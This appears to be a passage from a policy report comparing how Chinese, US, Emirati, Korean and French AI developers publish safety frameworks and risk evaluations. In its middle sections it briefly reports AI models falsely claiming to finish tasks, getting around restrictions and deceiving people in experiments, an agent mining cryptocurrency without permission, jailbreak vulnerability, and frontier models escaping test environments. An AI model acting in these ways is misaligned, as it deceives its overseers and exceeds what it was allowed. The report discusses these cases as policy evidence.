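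The Future of Life Institute accepts part of this argument. Its graders received the note on Chinese law so that they would not rely on assumptions from the US and Europe, where companies largely govern themselves and document their practices publicly. But the institute advised DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai to do more than follow regulation. It described complete deference to government guidance as "complete passivity" in the face of the most extreme risks.

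The argument works only if officials learn about the same risks that US companies publish. The filings barely cover those risks, and NDTV notes that no law requires companies to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) concludes that control over politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules. *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) finds that safety standards released in March 2025 contain practices that fit the Communist Party's control of information. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a state safety benchmark officials began building in July 2026 addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.

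This may be changing. In May 2026, three Chinese government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and told developers to improve their ability to detect and block improper behaviour, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. NDTV reports a draft cybercrime law that would require companies to monitor their models and prevent people from using them to write malicious code. The argument that Chinese companies answer to regulators will become much stronger if these rules lead to tests whose results officials can read.

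Even then, officials may not know everything a company keeps from the public. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* cites Financial Times reporting that Alibaba and Tencent refused to give customers' loan data to a national credit scoring scheme. The case shows that large Chinese companies sometimes resist official requests, although loan data is very different from a safety evaluation.

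Critics of the filing system also include researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba, who assessed its strengths and weaknesses. CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China’s Growing AI Oversight* reports that the system remains opaque for developers. DeepSeek later published its own risk policy even though Chinese regulators already oversaw its public services, which suggests that public promises are not redundant.

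### Companies publish what the law requires

Developers published several of their most important documents shortly before or after a deadline.

| Deadline | What it was | Documents from around that time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Voluntary deadline that companies accepted in Seoul | First frameworks from Meta and G42 |
| 2 August 2025 | EU rules on new general-purpose models began to apply | xAI's final framework (August), Google DeepMind's version 3.0 (September) |
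| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 took effect | Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025) |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission could enforce its rules | Google DeepMind's version 3.1 (April), OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May) |

The Future of Life Institute makes the same connection, observing that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached. Timing alone is weak evidence, because these companies also release new models every few months and might have updated their frameworks anyway. But Anthropic and OpenAI stated that they wrote two of the documents to comply with the law, which removes most of the doubt about those two.

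Legal requirements cannot explain why frameworks exist. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, more than two years before SB 53 took effect, and G42 published one although no law in the UAE appears to have required it. Legal requirements also cannot explain Anthropic's promise to publish reports on some models that only its staff use, since California asks only for confidential summaries of the risk from such use.

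Chinese and Korean companies also tend to disclose what their own laws cover. Chow reports in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that DeepSeek published its statement on how its models work while Beijing was tightening its oversight of the industry. DeepSeek writes that the statement protects users' "right to know". The statement explains how the models are trained and warns about hallucinations, which is close to what China's national standard requires. Naver's new framework is more specific about labelling AI output, which South Korea's AI Basic Act requires, than about testing models.

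#### Mistral

The legal explanation does not easily account for Mistral. The French company promised a framework in Seoul and later signed the EU Code, but it had not published a full framework by June 2026. Mistral ranked last in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which the institute found striking because the EU is a leader in regulating AI safety.

Mistral may still have complied with the law by giving officials a complete framework without publishing it, because the Code does not require signatories to publish a full one. The institute also stopped collecting evidence two months before the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. The case is therefore more a warning about European law than a refutation, because a law that mainly requires reports to a regulator may do little for the public.

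### Companies behind the frontier have less to disclose

In September 2026, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, suggested that US developers, with their massive computing power, may perceive risks that Chinese developers cannot, according to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*. He concluded that Chinese companies may need to speed up until they can feel those risks too. One reason to treat his conclusion with caution is that Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment those companies would need.

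The capability gap may also be too small to explain why Chinese developers disclose less. In February 2026, The Star reported that Chinese models were closer to their US rivals than ever, and few observers now put the best Chinese models more than a year behind. A developer one year behind in December 2026 would have models roughly as capable as the leading US models of December 2025. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had already published detailed tests of dangerous capabilities.

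A company can publish useful results even when its model is not dangerous. Most of Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 3.1 Pro were below the company's alert levels, but they still give readers a baseline for the next model. A framework is most useful before a model reaches a threshold, because the company can then decide on safeguards without the pressure of an imminent release.

Chinese models also show some of the behaviour that worries US developers. Mint reports that models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek falsely claimed to have completed tasks, tried to get around restrictions and deceived people in controlled experiments.

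It seems unlikely that DeepSeek published a policy before Alibaba and Z.ai because it had a clear lead over them. When the Future of Life Institute chose companies for its index in April 2026, DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable, though it released a stronger one soon afterwards.

Naver fits the explanation better. A company that builds shopping agents, partly with other companies' models, has less reason to test regularly for biological weapons risks than a company training the world's most capable model. But Naver did not cite weaker models as a reason for its change, so the link to its position behind the frontier is an inference.

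A more plausible version of Xu's argument is that companies trying to catch up spend less on safety. Tu Jinhao, a former DeepSeek researcher, said on a podcast that the drive to match the US had overshadowed safety work in China and that most computing power went to training, according to *Chinese AI Companies Defend Their Safety Practices Amid Western Criticism*, an AI-assisted summary from tech360.tv. If he is right, some companies publish few results because they run few tests, which would be worse than having little to report.

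### Political control keeps Chinese companies quiet

The main example people give of political control is DeepSeek's unpublished risk evaluation. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* (2025) noted that, unlike US companies, Chinese companies do not announce such findings. Chang and Hsiao say Beijing's cautious approach drives companies to keep information about AI risks confidential.

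A Chinese developer that published alarming results could seem to be taking the American side, because Chinese media have dismissed US safety warnings as "fear marketing". The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, imposing an internet blackout and detaining those responsible. This is a journalist's speculation, but anyone who expected such treatment would hesitate to disclose problems voluntarily.

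Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks China takes AI risk seriously. But in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she and her host discuss how Beijing might respond to a major security incident by closing access to its models without disclosing what happened. This forecast is based only on Beijing's response to COVID-19, a crisis in a different field.

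Several cases count against a general ban on discussing AI risks:

- DeepSeek's peer-reviewed evaluation of R1 found open models, including R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, particularly vulnerable to prompts designed to bypass their safeguards, according to Longterm Wiki's *DeepSeek Warns of Jailbreak Risks in Open-Source AI Models*.
- Alibaba researchers described how their agent mined cryptocurrency without permission.
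- DeepSeek lists loss of control among the main risks in its policy.
- Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's internet regulator, warned in September 2026 about frontier models that escape test environments and attack outside systems, according to Outlook India.

Chinese officials raise AI risk themselves, so they can hardly treat the subject as forbidden. In February 2025, China also launched a network that it describes as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees this as part of a more concrete Chinese discussion of catastrophic risks. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes a party-state that constrains and prods Chinese companies but does not fully control them.

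Political control may still affect particular cases, especially a serious incident that embarrassed the government, and it may vary over time. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Beijing's balance between control and growth shifts with its view of China's technological and economic position. But nobody has publicly identified an order to withhold a severe-risk evaluation, so political control is a reasonable but unproven explanation.

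### Companies disclose to those they need to reassure

G42 has strong reasons to reassure Americans. Its most advanced chips come from US companies, which need licences from Washington to export them to the UAE. Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024 came with an agreement on safe and secure AI development, which included assurances to the US and UAE governments. A framework that resembles those of leading US companies could help G42 show that it is a trustworthy partner.

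G42 gave a different reason. In *Abu Dhabi’s G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern*, Cabral reports that the company presented the framework as the culmination of its pledge in Seoul, and that its chief executive, Peng Xiao, described it as a commitment to safety. Cabral doesn't mention US chips or export licences. G42 planned to put basic security protocols in place during the first six months. These would interest US officials, but any careful developer would need them. G42 also promises in the framework to give the UAE government more detailed information, so it probably didn't write the framework only for US officials.

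Z.ai and MiniMax had to reassure investors when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, but those investors do not seem to have demanded the kind of safety information that US developers publish. The companies raised about $558 million and $619 million respectively, according to *China and the US Are Running Different AI Races* (Zhao, 2026). Z.ai still had no safety framework in June. By mid-September, SemiAnalysis had found no major Chinese developer, including these two, that had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

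Companies also use a listing document for a different purpose from a framework, which is to warn investors about things that could reduce the value of their shares, such as a new regulation, a lawsuit or the loss of access to chips. A severe risk to the public belongs there only if it could also affect the business. Even from a long list of such warnings, outsiders could not learn whether the company had tested a model for biological risks or what result would stop a release. Listing documents can contain more, as Anthropic's filing does with its report on the automated-research threshold. Anthropic had something specific to report because that threshold was already in its policy.

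DeepSeek may have a foreign audience in mind. More than ten countries had banned or restricted its service by early 2026, according to tech360.tv, and people around the world download its models. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an emerging international discussion. A company interested only in Chinese officials would have less reason to appeal to that discussion. But DeepSeek has not said whether it wrote the policy to win back foreign users, and 刘 reports a different aim, to manage risks while preserving the value of open weights.

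The "fear marketing" charge is a version of this explanation applied to US companies. According to this charge, they publish alarming findings to impress customers and investors and to protect their lead. Publicity probably plays some part. But 刘 also reports that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Such delays are expensive, so marketing is unlikely to explain everything these companies publish.

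### Open weights let outsiders do the testing

DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers let anyone download the weights of many of their models. Supporters of open weights can argue that this provides deeper transparency than a system card, because researchers do not have to trust the developer's account. Outside groups test these models. For example, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* describes a platform that independently evaluates frontier models. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

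Outside tests can replace some parts of a developer's report better than others.

| Question | Can outsiders answer it with the weights? |
|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Yes, with enough expertise and computing power |
| What could it do if someone removed its refusals? | Yes |
| Do the filters on the company's own service work? | No, but they can test the service directly |
| What did the developer know before release? | No |
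| Why did the developer consider the model safe enough? | No |
| Did anything go wrong during training? | No |
| Does the developer have a more dangerous model that it has not released? | No |

Timing is the most serious problem. A developer that finds before release that a model could help someone build a biological weapon can keep the weights private, but if an outsider finds this a month after release, people may already have copies that nobody can recall. According to Mint, Moonshot began a review after researchers got its Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. The research was useful, but Moonshot could have learned the same thing from its own tests before anyone downloaded the models.

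DeepSeek accepts much of this in its policy. 刘 explains that once the company releases a model's weights, it has less control over how people use the model, and the weights do not include the safety filters on DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek therefore promises to test every model it plans to open with those filters removed. Outside tests would then be a second check, which is a better role for them.

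Alibaba published no dangerous-capability results for Qwen3-Max either, even though it kept the weights private and outsiders could not examine the model as they could an open one. If open weights were the main reason Alibaba did not publish such results, we would expect it to disclose more about its closed models.

### Paired comparisons

Comparing similar companies helps separate the effects of law from those of a company's own choices.

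| Companies | Same main AI law? | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | Yes, China's | DeepSeek has a public risk policy and paid for an outside assessment; Alibaba had no framework by June 2026 |
| Anthropic and xAI | Yes, SB 53 | Anthropic promises regular risk reports; xAI's 2025 framework said it "may publish" information |
| G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute | Yes, the UAE's | Both signed in Seoul, but only G42 has published a framework |
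| Mistral and Z.ai | No | Both signed in Seoul, and neither had published a full framework by June 2026 |
| xAI and Alibaba | No | Both received a D for information sharing |

The first three pairs show that a shared legal system leaves companies a lot of freedom. DeepSeek and Alibaba also have the same regulators and face similar political pressure, so neither factor can easily explain the difference between them. The need to reassure foreign partners may better explain the difference between G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. G42 is a company with American investors and suppliers, while the institute is a government research body that may have less need to reassure such partners. However, one pair of Emirati developers is not enough to establish a pattern.

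Mistral and Z.ai were in the same position under very different laws, despite having made the same promise in Seoul. xAI and Alibaba are less alike, because xAI had at least published a framework. Still, both pairs suggest that weak disclosure is not a particularly Chinese problem.

None of the six explanations accounts well for the difference between Anthropic and xAI. The two companies face much the same legal duties and compete for many of the same customers and investors. The views of the people who run each company may matter more than any outside pressure. This would also help explain why Anthropic published a framework before any law required one.

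How other Chinese companies respond to DeepSeek's policy could help test some of these explanations. If Alibaba and Z.ai publish similar documents while Chinese law stays the same, competition or foreign customers would be a more likely cause than regulation. If they wait until China's mandatory standard for AI agents takes effect and then publish only what it requires, that would support the legal explanation.
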